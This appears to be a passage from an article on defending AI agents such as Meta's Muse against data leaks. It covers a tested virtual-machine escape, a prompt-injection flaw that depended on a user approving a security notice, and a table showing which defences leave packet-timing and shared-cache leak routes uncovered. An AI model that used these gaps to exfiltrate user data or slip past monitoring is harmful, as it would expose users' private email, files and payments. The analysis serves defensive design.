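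The damage did not spread to Meta's other customers, but the one virtual machine it affected held almost everything of value to the targeted user. NebuSec carried out the attack in a test, and TechRadar found no reports of anyone using it against real users. NebuSec said Meta had patched the flaws before publication, although Meta had not publicly confirmed this.

The result is also weaker evidence for the security of the outer boundary than it seems. TechRadar says only that the researchers did not demonstrate a way to reach the shared server or other users' machines. A failed attempt by a capable attacker would be stronger evidence. A month earlier, Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, had reported a flaw in the same boundary that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta.

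UNN's account of the same report, *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch*, adds that Meta's engineers found several such flaws in the weeks before the launch, at least one of them related to a weakness discovered in Linux's virtualisation software in July. Several teams worked nights and weekends to repair them. An unnamed source at Meta called the result hasty and said many leading engineers considered a major breach inevitable. One employee's account can't establish what many engineers believed, but the repairs show that Meta took the risk seriously. The company offers its top bounty, $300,000, for an escape from the virtual machine.

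### Which layers cover which routes

NebuSec's attack sent data out over the network, the route that most of these layers guard. The table shows how the eight layers, and two protections for shared infrastructure listed at the bottom, apply to each main route. A dash means the layer does essentially nothing on that route.

| Layer | Words of the reply | Web requests and other actions | Packet traffic | Shared caches |
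|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation and permissions | Leaves less to reveal | Leaves less to send | – | Keeps omitted secrets out of the cache |
| Input screening | Stops some attacks | Stops some attacks | – | – |
| Model training | Refuses some requests | Refuses some actions | – | – |
| Limits on tools | – | Removes some actions | – | – |
| Outbound-request control | – | Blocks some destinations | – | – |
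| Safe display and output filter | Blocks known text | Blocks some images and links | – | – |
| User confirmation | – | Lets the user stop an action | – | – |
| Logging and response | Helps after a leak | Helps after a leak | – | May reveal repeated guessing |
| Packet padding | – | – | Obscures sizes | – |
| Separate caches | – | – | – | Block leaks between accounts |

The packet-traffic column is empty because none of the eight layers defends against this kind of leak. An eavesdropper only records messages that the service has to send, so there is no suspicious prompt to screen or forbidden address to block. Data minimisation can't hide the subject of the manager's question, because the model needs the question to answer it. Even with Lockdown Mode on, someone watching her connection could measure the size and timing of ChatGPT's replies.

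The cache column is nearly empty for a similar reason. When a customer tests a guess, the request looks like an ordinary one from an ordinary account. A provider might find hundreds of similar guesses in its logs, but a single correct one would be hard to notice.

All eight layers have an entry in the web-request column, but five of the entries are "some", and Muse had equivalents of nearly all eight layers. The number of filled cells is therefore a poor measure of safety. The empty cells are more useful to an operator, because they show gaps and another input detector would not fill any of them.

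The table also omits the provider as a possible source of leaks. Meta limits its employees' access to Muse users' data by company policy, not by encryption. It has announced a version that would encrypt the virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, but AI Central reports that this version was not ready at launch and had no release date. None of the eight layers would stop an employee with legitimate access to the machine from misusing that access.

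### What the layers cost

Fixed limits mainly reduce what a system can do. Lockdown Mode removes some functions for everyone who switches it on, and the link check makes private links harder to use. Model-based checks such as DataFilter add delay, though often less than a second. Waiting for a person's approval can take far longer. Muse keeps working after its user has closed the computer, but pauses for approval before it sends an email or makes a payment. Approving should take the user a few seconds, but if they are asleep, the task can be delayed until morning.

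False alarms matter more as an assistant reads more. Suppose it reads 200 emails and web pages a day, one in 100,000 contains an attack, and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Even if the detector catches every attack, the user gets about one false alarm a day and one real alarm about every 500 days. By the time a real one arrives, she may well be approving alarms without reading them.

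A flaw reported in Muse in September depended on such an approval. According to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*, an attacker had to get the user to ask Muse about a malicious page, and the user then had to choose "allow" on a security notice. The attacker might then have reached the user's private email and files. Meta responded by making its warnings more prominent, which should help users who missed the notice but won't help much if they have already learned to dismiss it.

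Some limits protect users without asking them anything. When a Muse user approves a purchase, the payment service Stripe Link creates a card number for that one transaction, so the agent never handles the real card details. A thief who copied the number should not be able to buy anything else with it. Email is harder to protect this way, because a message that has reached the wrong person can't expire like a card number. An operator could let the assistant write freely to people the manager already corresponds with, and have it ask her only about new recipients. She would get fewer questions, and would be more likely to notice a request to write to a stranger.
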